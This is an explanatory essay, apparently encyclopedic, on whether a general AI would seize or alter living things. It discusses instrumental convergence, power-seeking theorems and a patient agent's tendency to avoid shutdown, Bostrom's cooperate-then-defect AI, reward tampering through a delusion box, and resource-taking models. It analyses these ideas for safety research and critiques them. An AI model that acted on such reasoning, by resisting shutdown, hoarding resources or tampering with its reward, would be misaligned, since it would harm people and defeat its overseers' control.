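# Whether a general AI would have reason to influence the biological world

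## What the question asks

A general AI is an artificial intelligence system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people and can plan and act towards goals. The biological world here means all living things, including humans, and the conditions of air, water, temperature and land they need. Researchers in AI safety, who study how AI systems might cause harm and how developers might prevent it, disagree about what a general AI would do to the biological world. Some expect it to consume or displace most life on Earth, while others expect it to take little notice of living things.

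A general AI is software that runs on chips and electricity. It doesn't eat or breathe, and it has no obvious stake in a forest or a human body. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, gave a well-known reason why it might still take an interest in both. His chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) describes an AI that can rearrange matter throughout the solar system. Such an AI feels neither hatred nor love for people, he wrote, "but you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". In the preceding sentence, he wrote that the rearrangement is fatal if the AI pays no regard to its effect on "biology and people", a condition the famous line leaves out.

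Yudkowsky later put the same thought in economic terms, in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted and answered point by point. In the version Caplan (2016) printed, the AI makes paperclips, and leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost, which is the paperclips it could have made from that person's atoms. This is a better starting point than the slogan because an agent can weigh an opportunity cost. The AI might have little use for more paperclips, find people a difficult source of metal, or care about them.

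### Goals and indifference

Omohundro (2008), an early paper on how advanced AI is likely to behave, counts a system as an artificial intelligence only if it "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". These goals can be final, meaning the agent wants them for their own sake, or instrumental, meaning it wants them because they help with something else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an AI whose only final goal is to calculate decimals of pi. That AI would want electricity only because calculation uses it.

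People have many instrumental goals that involve things they don't value for their own sake. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares give the examples of pit mines and silage, the fermented grass that farmers feed to cattle, on their website If Anyone Builds It, under the question *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?* They reply that no digital realm exists apart from physical infrastructure. Just as people dig for copper ore without valuing it for itself, an AI could have reason to act on living things without having a final goal that involves them. It could also have a final goal that does involve them, for instance because a conservation agency built it to look after a nature reserve.

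Much of the argument concerns an indifferent AI, one that does not care either way what happens to living things. Bostrom argues that such a mind is possible because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. An evolved creature could be expected to care about food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these even slightly. Whether developers are likely to build an indifferent AI is a separate question. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, describes what a "truly indifferent" AI would do and leaves the likelihood of indifference to other arguments. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to him, thinks complete indifference is a less likely cause of human deaths than war between AI systems, violence during a takeover, or AI preferences that happen to conflict with human survival.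 It seems best to treat the indifferent AI as a simplified case, roughly as physicists treat a frictionless surface, and use it to see what reasons an AI would have to influence living things even if it did not care about them.

An indifferent AI is also distinct from a misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its developers intended. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned. That system would still care about people in a way. Conversely, a company might deliberately build an AI to run a smelter and give it no concern for the fish downstream. It would be indifferent to the fish but have exactly the goals its developers intended.

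### Four ways of influencing life

An AI can use up living things. It might burn a forest for power, or take the land and water the forest depends on.

A general AI can also change the biological world as a side effect of work done for another purpose. Soares describes an AI that encloses the sun in energy collectors (a Dyson sphere). The living world then freezes, although the AI had no use for anything in it. A more ordinary example is a power station that warms a river.

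An AI acts deliberately on the biological world when its plan is about the living things themselves. It might want to protect them, or to change what they do, for example by persuading a town to approve a new data centre. It might also want to remove them, as when Soares supposes that an AI would rather kill people than let them build a rival AI.

Finally, an AI can use living things as tools, which means keeping them alive and working. Examples are yeast that makes an industrial chemical and a technician paid to replace failed disks.

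The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. A dairy cow is a tool until the farmer sends it to slaughter, and then the farmer uses it up. Soares thinks that people keep cows whole partly because nobody yet knows how to reassemble the parts into something more useful. A creature can also fall under several headings at once. Bostrom remarks that humans might be threats to an AI and are certainly physical resources. The four are still worth separating because the reasons behind them stop applying under different conditions. An AI that found a better fuel than wood would no longer have that reason to burn the forest, but its power station might still warm the river.

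None of this implies harm. Just after the line about atoms, Yudkowsky considers a friendly AI with the same control over matter. He suggests that the underlying problem in medicine is that people can't program biological cells, and that an AI which solved this would cure cancer as a special case, along with diabetes and obesity. Such an AI would affect every human body, and so would have more influence on the biological world than one that cleared a few forests for solar panels.

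### Gain, cost and weight

One rule covers all four ways. An agent has reason, on balance, to act on living things when

$$G > C + W$$

Here $G$ is the expected gain to the agent's goals, which is the sum of each possible gain multiplied by its probability. $C$ measures what the agent uses, risks or gives up elsewhere by acting, including energy, equipment and time. $W$ is the weight the agent gives to leaving the living things as they are. It is zero for an indifferent AI and negative for one that wants them changed or gone.

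The terms have a precedent in Bostrom's paper. He lists reasons why a superintelligence without rivals might decline to develop some technology, including having no use for it (a low gain), finding it too expensive for the use it would get (a high cost), and holding a final value that forbids it (a positive weight). He also mentions binding commitments. A promise to leave a forest standing would count towards $W$ if the AI kept promises for their own sake, and towards $C$ if it kept them only because breaking one would spoil later bargains.

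An invented example shows how each term can reverse the answer. Suppose an AI wants only to calculate digits of pi, and it runs a data centre beside a wood. It could fell the wood and put up solar panels. Over their lifetime, the panels would add as many digits as the data centre now produces in 100 days. The felling, panels and cables would use up resources worth 60 days of that output.

| Case | Gain | Cost | Weight | Cost + weight | Result |
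|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is indifferent | 100 | 60 | 0 | 60 | Fells the wood |
| Its chips can use only a little more power | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60 | Leaves it |
| Townspeople would fight the felling in court | 100 | 110 | 0 | 110 | Leaves it |
| Developers gave the AI some care for woods | 100 | 60 | 50 | 110 | Leaves it |
| Its chips can use little more power, but it also wants a bare site | 40 | 60 | −30 | 30 | Fells the wood |

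Delay can also reverse the answer. Suppose the 100 days' worth of digits arrives as ten days' worth a year for ten years, while the AI gives up the full 60 days' worth now. A discount rate is how much less an agent values a result for each unit of time it is delayed. At 12% a year, the ten instalments are worth about 56.5 days today, which is less than 60, so even the indifferent AI leaves the wood standing.

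Soares applies the rule with $W$ set to zero when he writes that the question for an indifferent AI is whether the living world holds more energy than it takes to extract. The sun holds far more, but he considers this irrelevant because an AI could harvest both. That seems right as long as the AI has machines to spare. If it doesn't, sending machines to the wood keeps them from some richer site, and $C$ should include the lost output.

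Weight matters most when the other two terms nearly cancel. In the first row of the table, the AI comes out 40 days ahead, so a faint fondness for trees would not save the wood, though almost any fondness would if the AI came out only a few seconds ahead. Christiano's main objection to Soares is that an AI would gain so little from killing people that even a tiny preference, in either direction, would decide whether it did so. Horses are a historical example of the effect of weight. Their numbers fell steeply after cars took over their work, and Soares observes that the remaining horses are there because some people like having them around.

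Side effects need a slightly different reading of the rule. The agent isn't trying to do anything to the living things, so its gain is what it saves by taking no precautions. Say the data centre releases warm water into a stream, and building a cooling tower to prevent this would mean losing five days of output. The indifferent AI lets the stream warm, because doing so saves five days and has no drawback for the AI. It would do the same if building the tower meant losing only five minutes. Only a consequence for the AI itself, such as a fine or an intake pipe clogged with algae, would give it a reason to build the tower.

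The rule assumes an agent that weighs its options reasonably consistently. Thorstad notes that many arguments about AI motives model artificial agents as optimizing for goals, and that this assumption may not be obvious. A system that had learned its habits from human writing might spare or fell the wood without making any calculation like the one above.

### Reason, action and ability

An agent can have a reason to do something without doing it. Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom's account treats as one. The first is that certain things, such as power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. He gives the example of money, which would help with many of his own goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's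 welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In terms of the rule, the gain is large and the cost is close to nothing, so his choice depends on the weight he gives to these other values.

The bank example is less persuasive for an indifferent AI, which has no scruples about living things. If such an AI had a reason to influence them, only the effort or risk involved would hold it back. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether indifference is a realistic assumption.

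Thorstad adds that degree matters. Most people want to be paid, but few would rob a bank for money, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world. The rule therefore has to apply to each further step separately. An AI with good reason to clear one forest may have no reason to clear a tenth forest if it already has more electricity than its chips can use.

Ability is a third matter, separate from motive. Thorstad sets out a well-known argument for catastrophic risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. One premise is that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans, and another is that this will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity. Someone could accept that these systems would seek power but doubt that they could disempower humanity. Yudkowsky warns against inferring motive from ability, as in assuming that an AI would want an enormous cheesecake because it could bake one. He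 calls this the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy.

Ability does affect an AI's reasons in two ways, however. A less capable AI is less likely to succeed, which lowers its expected gain. If the pi-calculating AI had only a one in four chance of getting its panels to work, and got nothing otherwise, its expected gain would drop from 100 days to 25, and felling the wood would no longer be worth 60 days. A more capable AI can also do the same work with fewer resources. So an AI's conduct can change while its goals stay the same. Bostrom warns of an AI that cooperates with people because cooperation yields more decimals of pi, then stops cooperating once it expects more decimals from destroying humanity.

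Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a general AI with almost any final goal would have reason to take over the matter, energy and space that life depends on, unless its developers managed to make it care about living things. The opposing view is that an advanced mind would have little interest in living things. Singularity Weblog's *Artificial, Intelligent, and Completely Uninterested in You* questions whether such an AI would even stay on Earth. The physicist Frank Wilczek, in another chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, finds it plausible that mature technological societies turn inward, towards information and away from large-scale engineering. Thorstad makes neither forecast, but argues that the leading arguments, including theorems on power-seeking, fail to show that AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power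 by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power serves most goals but suspects that it may have little predictive value.

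## Whether most goals lead to a wish for resources

Some researchers think that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same things useful. Bostrom named this claim instrumental convergence. If it is right, it may be possible to predict whether an AI would want land, fuel or metal without knowing its final goal. Instrumental convergence is the usual explanation of why an indifferent AI would gain anything from the land, water and energy that life depends on, so it is relevant to the gain $G$ in the rule $G > C + W$.

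### The informal argument

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, in print 2008) gives an early version of the argument. Omohundro starts with a system that predicts the consequences of its actions and chooses the ones it expects to meet its goals. Such a system could change its own software, and a good change would benefit it for the rest of its existence, so he thinks almost every such system would look for improvements. It would also have reason to state its goals as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the system wants it. It would then protect that function from alteration and itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, and expects them in any sufficiently advanced system whose designers do not explicitly counteract them.

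A later statement of the argument, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), applies it to a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot has a reason to break into computers, because it needs computing power to run its algorithms, and to rob banks, because it could spend the money on chess books and tutors. It also has a reason to get resources early, because it can then use them for longer and others cannot take them first.

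Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. People don't usually have an urge to file a tax return, he points out, but filing one keeps them out of trouble that would get in the way of many other goals. He argues that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives Bostrom's list as survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and resources. Survival is on the list because an agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, even if it doesn't value its own existence.

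Applied to resources, the reasoning has four steps:

1. The agent's goal concerns the future, and acting on it takes matter, energy, money or computing time.
2. With more of these, the agent could do everything it can do now and some further things as well.
3. For most goals, at least one of those further things would improve the chance of success.
4. An intelligent agent will notice this and try to get more.

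Kind goals also lead to a wish for resources. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* reports Yudkowsky's point that someone who wanted to fill a galaxy with happy beings would need matter and energy, just as someone who wanted paperclips would.

The first three steps are only about what would help an agent, while the fourth is about what it would do. The fourth leaves out the possibility that the extra resources may not be worth what it takes to get them, or may belong to somebody the agent cares about. Most of the philosophical criticism concerns this step. The third step is also somewhat vague, since it isn't clear what "most goals" means when there are infinitely many possible goals.

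### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave "most" an exact meaning. They describe the world as a finite set of states. At each time step the agent is in one state, and its action determines, sometimes with an element of chance, which state comes next. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each state and stands for the agent's goal. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much a reward counts when it arrives one step later. (They call $\gamma$ the discount rate. A discount rate of 12% per step, in the sense used earlier, corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 0.89.) For an agent that passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ the total value is

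$$R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \ldots$$

The highest total that an agent can expect from a starting state $s$ is $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$. Turner and colleagues model a highly intelligent agent as one that always achieves this total.

They take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging the best total over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

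The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent receives the reward for its current state whatever it does next. The fraction in front turns a sum over an endless future into something like an average per step.

Their main example has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can shut down permanently, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right. It cannot leave a room once it has entered. Each room has an entrance, an upper state and a lower state. In the right room, the agent can stay in the upper or lower state indefinitely, or move between them. The left room is the same except that the agent cannot stay in the upper state for more than one step at a time.

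Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A single random number averages 1/2, and the better of two averages 2/3. This gives the following values for power, with $\gamma = 0.9$ in the last column:

| Where the agent is | What it can do | Power | At $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Accept one reward forever | $\frac{1}{2}$ | 0.50 |
| Lower state, left room | Stay, or alternate with the upper state | $\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{\gamma}{2}\right)$ | 0.59 |
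| Lower state, right room | Choose the better of two states and stay there | $\frac{2}{3}$ | 0.67 |

These averages depend on the rewards being random. For example, an agent that gets a reward only for being shut down would do best to shut down. Turner and colleagues avoid relying on one particular distribution of rewards by taking a reward function and considering all its relabellings, which are the different ways of assigning its numbers to states.

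The simplest case is a reward of 1 in one of the eight states and 0 in the rest. Going left is best for three of the eight possible placements, going right is best for three, and shutting down is best for only one. If the 1 is in the starting state, the choice makes no difference.

To see why the right room has an advantage over the left, suppose the upper left state has a reward of 10, the upper right state has a reward of 8, and every other state has a reward of 0. A patient agent goes right, where it can collect 8 on every step, because in the left room it could collect the 10 only on every second step, for an average of 5. If the two rewards are swapped, the agent still goes right, where it can now collect 10 on every step. The left room can't be strictly better both before and after a swap, because whenever a reward function makes it strictly better, swapping the rewards of matching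 states makes the right room strictly better.

The general theorem extends this swapping argument. Suppose that one action leaves open a relabelled copy of every future that another action leaves open, and that the agent cannot reach the states in question by a different first move. Then, for any starting reward function, the action with more futures is better under at least as many relabellings as the other. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for power. They also show that very patient agents tend to avoid shutdown, since a shut-down agent has only one future. They illustrate this with Pac-Man, with its usual scoring removed. For most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, a patient player would still avoid the ghosts.

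The result is not true by definition. In another of the paper's small examples, one move leads to a position with power 3/4 and another to a position with power 2/3. The move to the position with less power is still the best one with probability 2/3, because going through the position with more power is a detour for most goals.

The two rooms contain no fuel and no other agent who might want it. Turner and colleagues conjecture, by extrapolating from their results, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking agents would disempower others. They also caution that in most real tasks the agent cannot observe the whole world, and that trained systems rarely behave optimally. A separate model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares does deal with resources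 directly.

The conjecture covers the step that matters most for the biological world, from keeping options open to taking something a living thing needs. Keeping options open could even give an agent a reason to leave living things alone. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options. Extinction is also hard to reverse, so an agent that might later use a species would have some reason to keep it.

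### Helping, pursuing and going to extremes

The chess robot robs banks because it cares only about chess, while Thorstad has other values that would stop him from doing so. He names the two claims in Bostrom's account and treats the question of degree as a third.

| Claim | Money, for a person | Electricity, for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization: it would help with many goals | A larger bank balance would be useful | More power would mean more computation |
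| Goal Pursuit: many agents would be likely to seek it | People work for pay | The AI tries to increase its supply |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: many agents would seek it to an extreme degree | A few people try to rule the world | The AI takes so much that humanity permanently loses control of its future |

In terms of the rule, Goal Realization only requires $G$ to be positive. Goal Pursuit requires $G$ to be larger than $C + W$. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires $G$ to stay larger than $C + W$ even at late steps, when the AI already has a great deal.

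One argument for the catastrophic claim is that developers will build misaligned systems, and that these systems would pursue their goals to the extreme. Thorstad replies that slight misalignment would not be enough. The system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or have another goal strong enough to outweigh it. He grants that training can produce the wrong goals, as when a simple game-playing agent learned to collect keys and ignore the chests it was supposed to open. But he expects fewer such mistakes from systems that have learned from vast amounts of human writing. He asked GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, to suppose it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

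Turner (2022) argues against this kind of reassurance in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, pointing out that an AI might know what people wanted and still not do it, because it is searching for plans that score highly on some other objective. The GPT-4o conversation is evidence against an older picture, in which a machine takes a badly worded instruction literally because it doesn't know what else people care about. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do if it controlled a laboratory, since a system can describe the right action without choosing it.

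Thorstad's first objection to the theorem is that it supports a different premise from the one its defenders need. If an AI were already trying to disempower humanity, a tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why switching it off might fail, but not why it was trying to disempower anyone in the first place. Power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is also compatible with good aims. An agent could put itself in the best position to achieve its goals and then use that position to save the whales.

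He also doubts that we can learn much about any particular agent from relabellings. Suppose the agent in the two-room example puts a value of 3 on being shut down, 2 on the upper and lower states of the left room, 1 on those of the right room and 0 on the rest, so that it will shut down. Most relabellings of those values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. The number of relabellings that lead it to avoid shutdown matters only if it could easily have ended up with different values.

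Thorstad makes the point with a human case. Say he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Reversing the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that a slightly different upbringing would have reversed them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions greatly increases the number of relabellings that favour a crime, and hardly changes how likely he was to become a criminal. (A further objection of his uses a large set of harmless states called Dreamland.)

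Turner and colleagues saw part of this problem themselves. They write that some relabellings may be more likely than others in practice, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. In his dissertation, Turner extends the results to many decision procedures that are not optimal. Changing the settings of these procedures can point them at different goals, as is often true of useful training methods. He also shows that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

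This largely answers the complaint that real systems are not perfect optimizers, but it leaves the objection about relabelling mostly unanswered, because developers do not choose settings at random. The theorem seems most useful as a starting point for someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals and should therefore expect it to keep its options open. Anyone who knows how developers trained the agent should use that better evidence instead.

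### Desires drawn at random

Gallow grants the defenders of convergence an assumption that Thorstad disputes. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He then asks whether some kinds of choice are still more likely than others, that is, whether a given option among $n$ has a better than $1/n$ chance of being the rational one.

Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it makes sense to pursue. He says being a billionaire might help him, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some defenders have told him that a superintelligence would face much lower costs. He answers that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say a superintelligence's costs are low without assuming something about its desires. That goes too far for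 physical costs, because if a more capable AI can clear a wood with half the energy, it gives up less of whatever else it wanted the energy for.

Gallow proves that if two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first action and infinitely many favour the second. A few examples therefore can't show that desires tend to favour one action, and we have to compare the proportion that favours each. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or give it more choices later. He does not find a bias towards acquiring resources, or towards survival, technology or better thinking.

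A defender could object that resources are useful mostly because of what they make possible later, which a model of a single decision would miss. But Gallow also considers sequences of decisions, and the bias towards having more choices later comes from these. He stresses that having more choices is not the same as having more resources or power, although they may go together in a particular case. Cash usually gives an agent more choices. Seizing a town's power station might give it more electricity but end any chance of trading with the town. Thorstad cites Gallow for the similar point that disempowering people in general could leave an AI with fewer agents to interact with. So the bias favours taking a resource only if doing so leaves the agent with more choices overall.

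### Agents with many values

Heylighen makes a different criticism in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), which is that intelligent agents don't maximize one thing. According to Heylighen, evolution gave animals many partly independent mechanisms for judging what is good or bad for them. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Fear can suddenly override hunger when a twig cracks. People eat without restraint when they are very hungry and remember that they want to lose weight when they are less hungry. Heylighen thinks this inconsistency is useful because an extreme plan that suits one value usually conflicts with the others.

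He sees a rudimentary version of the same thing in large language models, which learn from texts by people with many different values. In his view, such a model would not propose feeding people into a paperclip factory, because nothing it has learned makes that a plausible step. He adds that AI systems have not had to compete for food or territory, so they have no inherited drive for resources or dominance.

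Heylighen also argues that an agent with one overriding goal could not function well in the real world, because it would have too many possibilities to check. Even chess, with about 30 moves available at each of about 60 turns, has around $4 \times 10^{88}$ possible sequences of moves. An AI that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider rust, earthquakes, termites, tree roots, nesting birds and much else, and every way of dealing with each.

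The argument from complexity is less convincing than the argument from many values. An agent can act on a goal without checking every possibility. Heylighen himself describes the rules of thumb that problem-solvers use to do this, and "get more money first" is one that saves a lot of planning. An AI that could never list every obstacle would still have a reason to deal with tree roots cracking the foundations of its building. The lack of an inherited appetite is also weak evidence that an AI wouldn't seek resources. In Bostrom's example, people file tax returns without any appetite for doing so.

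If an agent has many values, some of them are likely to give weight to living things. That raises $W$, which can decide a close case but doesn't guarantee restraint. Humans, Heylighen's main example of agents with many competing values, have cleared a great deal of forest.

### How much, and from where

Despite these objections, an agent that acts in the world needs some resources. Even an AI that looks after a nature reserve needs enough electricity to run its sensors. How much an agent needs depends on its goal and on whatever else it values.

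Gallow gives the example of an agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would delay the milk. The pi-calculating AI is at the other extreme, since it can always use more electricity to calculate more digits if it has the chips.

Even a goal with a definite end can lead to a large demand for resources. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computers to prove a single mathematical conjecture. Turner explains that the machine is maximizing its probability of success, and that letting people use resources for other purposes would lower that probability. If the machine already had a 99% chance of finding the proof, all the computers in the world could add at most one percentage point. It would still pursue that gain if it cared about nothing else and lost nothing by continuing, but it would probably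 stop if it gave even modest weight to the people and forests in its way.

The arguments from Omohundro onwards also don't establish where the resources would come from. An AI that needs more electricity could buy it from the grid, put solar panels in a desert or burn a forest. Similarly, according to the LessWrong Wiki, an observer could predict that an agent would pursue the things that help with most goals, but not the specific actions it would take. Whether an AI would burn the forest depends on how much energy the forest holds and how hard that energy would be to extract, compared with the other sources within reach.

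## Whether an AI with digital goals would stay inside computers

Some people expect an advanced AI to want almost nothing from outside its data centre, because it exists inside computers and so might only want things that exist there too. Such an AI would have little reason to choose between the grid, the desert and the forest.

### The case for staying

The simplest argument that such an AI would stay inside computers is based on its training. Developers train a language model to predict text, then reward it for answers that people rate highly or for code that passes its tests. Rabbits like clover because rabbits that ate it had more offspring. Similarly, an AI trained to produce good text and code might come to value them, and nothing in its training would have made it want land or sunlight. The argument appears mostly as a question from readers, such as one that Yudkowsky and Soares answer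 on the If Anyone Builds It website.

A stronger argument comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a number called the reward after it acts, and learns to act in ways that make future rewards larger. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), asked what such an agent would do if it could alter its own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's sensors and can replace anything that passes through. The agent writes the box's program, so an agent that seeks reward can set the box to output the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

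It would do this before it was certain that it had such a box. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to having one, and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it would get if it had the box and didn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar{r} + (1-P)$, which generously assumes that the agent would get full reward if there were no box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

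$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}$$

If honest work earns it 0.5 on average, it switches by the time it is two-thirds sure. If honest work earns 0.9, it may wait until it is about 91% sure.

An agent like this seems to need nothing from the biological world. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user, except that it can still reason and receive information about the world. They expect an agent with a specific goal to use the box as well, because it can show itself the observations that count as success. They expect the same of an agent that wants to predict its inputs, because it can make them monotonous. Only an agent that wants knowledge would look to the outside world instead of relying on the box, because it learns nothing from a signal it has programmed itself.

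Many tasks also require few resources. Gallow's milk-fetching agent, for example, would gain nothing by hoarding them. In 1956 Herbert Simon suggested designing agents that "satisfice", meaning they carry out any plan that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. If a satisficing AI were asked for a million digits of pi, it could compute them on a laptop and would then need no more electricity.

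The futurist John Smart proposed in his transcension hypothesis (2012) that advanced civilizations move towards ever smaller, denser and more efficient computing, and eventually end up in something like a black hole instead of spreading between the stars. He offered this as a reason why astronomers have found no sign of them. Wilczek made the milder suggestion that mature technological societies turn inward. An AI that followed the same path might withdraw from the Earth's surface.

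### Dreamland

People usually cite Turner and colleagues' theorem about keeping options open as a reason to expect AI systems to resist shutdown. Thorstad shows that the theorem can also predict that they would cut themselves off from the outside world. In the two-room example, he replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two Dreamland states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. Each state could stand for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

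Suppose Dreamland has 100 states, and the agent can also stay in any of them. If only one state carries a reward, that state could now be any of 107. Entering Dreamland is best for 100 of these, and entering each of the two rooms is best for three. Dreamland also scores higher on the measure of power, because the best of 100 random rewards averages 100/101, or about 0.99, compared with 0.67 for the right room.

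Thorstad presents the theorem's defenders with a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there, but then developers could easily fix the danger by teaching their agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike, value them about equally, and be no more attracted to Dreamland than to a single shutdown state. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this second answer. But if 99 extra states make no difference to what the agent does, it is hard to see why the original count, with one shutdown state against three in each room, should be much evidence about whether it would avoid shutdown.

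The second answer seems right, and it means that Dreamland is not evidence that AI systems would stay inside computers. We can learn little about what an agent wants from the number of virtual states someone can list. Dreamland also differs from any real computer because nothing outside it can interrupt the sheep-counting in Thorstad's diagram. In a data centre, the counting would stop if the cooling failed, so an agent that preferred to go on counting would have a reason to look after the cooling system.

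### What a goal is about and where its means lie

The general reply to the digital-goals argument is that an agent can need things it doesn't want for their own sake, as people need pit mines and silage. *If Anyone Builds It* adds the example of satellites, which people put into space to carry internet data to users on the ground. The things people do want for their own sake are a small part of the world they have altered to get them. Similarly, an AI that cared only about software could use matter and energy to build more chips and cool the ones it had.

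Mathematical goals are the clearest test because they aren't about anything in the physical world. Minsky's theorem-proving machine and the pi-calculating AI have goals unrelated to biology, but both could still use the electricity from another field of solar panels.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model this separation between goals and means. They divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and tries to maximize the total. Its actions in a region can consume or produce resources, and it can use resources gained in one region in another. The agent is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's possible states equally.

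Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions a cheap lunch if it gives back all the resources it needs and also yields some new ones. Building solar panels is an example, since they eventually return more energy than it took to make them. The two prove that if an agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it could without outside resources, then every optimal plan takes something from that region. If the agent does care about the region, the result still holds as long as the improvement elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's state could matter to the agent, which is the largest possible value of $W$ in the rule $G > C + W$.

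The paper's illustration, the Bit Universe, represents each region as a row of bits. The agent can burn any bit, destroying it, to get one unit of energy, and can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants 1s and may value them more in some regions than in others.

In a two-region example with invented numbers, a data centre has ten bits, all 0, and a meadow has six 1s and four 0s. Each 1 in the data centre would be worth 1 to the agent, which starts with no energy. If the agent leaves the meadow alone, the best it can do is burn five of the data centre's bits and turn the other five into 1s.

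| Worth of each 1 in the meadow | Best plan for the meadow | 1s in the data centre | Total value | Total if it leaves the meadow alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Burn all ten bits | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.2 | Burn all ten bits | 10 | 10 | 6.2 |
| 0.8 | Burn the four 0s, keep the six 1s | 7 | 11.8 | 9.8 |
| 3 | Turn the four 0s into 1s | 3 | 33 | 23 |

In the second row, the agent cares a little about the meadow but still destroys it. After it has burned the meadow's 0s, it gains one more 1 in the data centre for every two meadow 1s it burns, so it keeps burning them unless each is worth at least half as much to it as a 1 in the data centre. In the last row, the agent cares a great deal about the meadow and draws on the data centre to improve it, though the creatures living there might have preferred it as it was.

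Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that, whatever its values, the agent in this toy universe doesn't leave a region alone. That conclusion depends on the agent wanting more 1s. If it instead wanted the meadow to stay as it is, and valued each unchanged bit at more than half a 1 in the data centre, it would leave all ten bits untouched. Their general model allows such values, so caring about a place doesn't always give an agent a reason to rearrange it.

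Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the result for indifferent agents unsurprising, and compares it to how he grinds coffee beans every morning, caring little for their welfare. The values of the regions come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers, and he sees no reason to think that designers would give a low value to the region where humans live. If they gave it a high value, resources would flow into it. He adds that designers could limit harmful trade-offs, for example by capping how much utility the agent can gain, or by telling it to ignore any action that people would be too likely to judge catastrophic.

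These are good objections to treating the model as a forecast about AI systems in general. They don't help the argument that an AI with digital goals would stay inside computers, because an AI that cares only about digital things gives the meadow no value. People who make that argument have already assumed the indifference that Thorstad questions.

The argument that an AI would turn inward has a similar weakness. Denser, more efficient computing would let an AI do the same work with fewer resources, but an AI that wanted as much computing as possible would use the freed resources to compute more. If new chips needed half the electricity, the pi-calculating AI could run twice as many. Smart's hypothesis also concerns where civilizations end up and leaves open what an AI would do to its surroundings on the way. If spreading out slowed the AI's thinking so much that distant chips weren't worth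 having, it would have some reason to build in one place and leave the rest of the Earth's surface alone, though it would still have to get its power from somewhere.

### Guarding a reward signal

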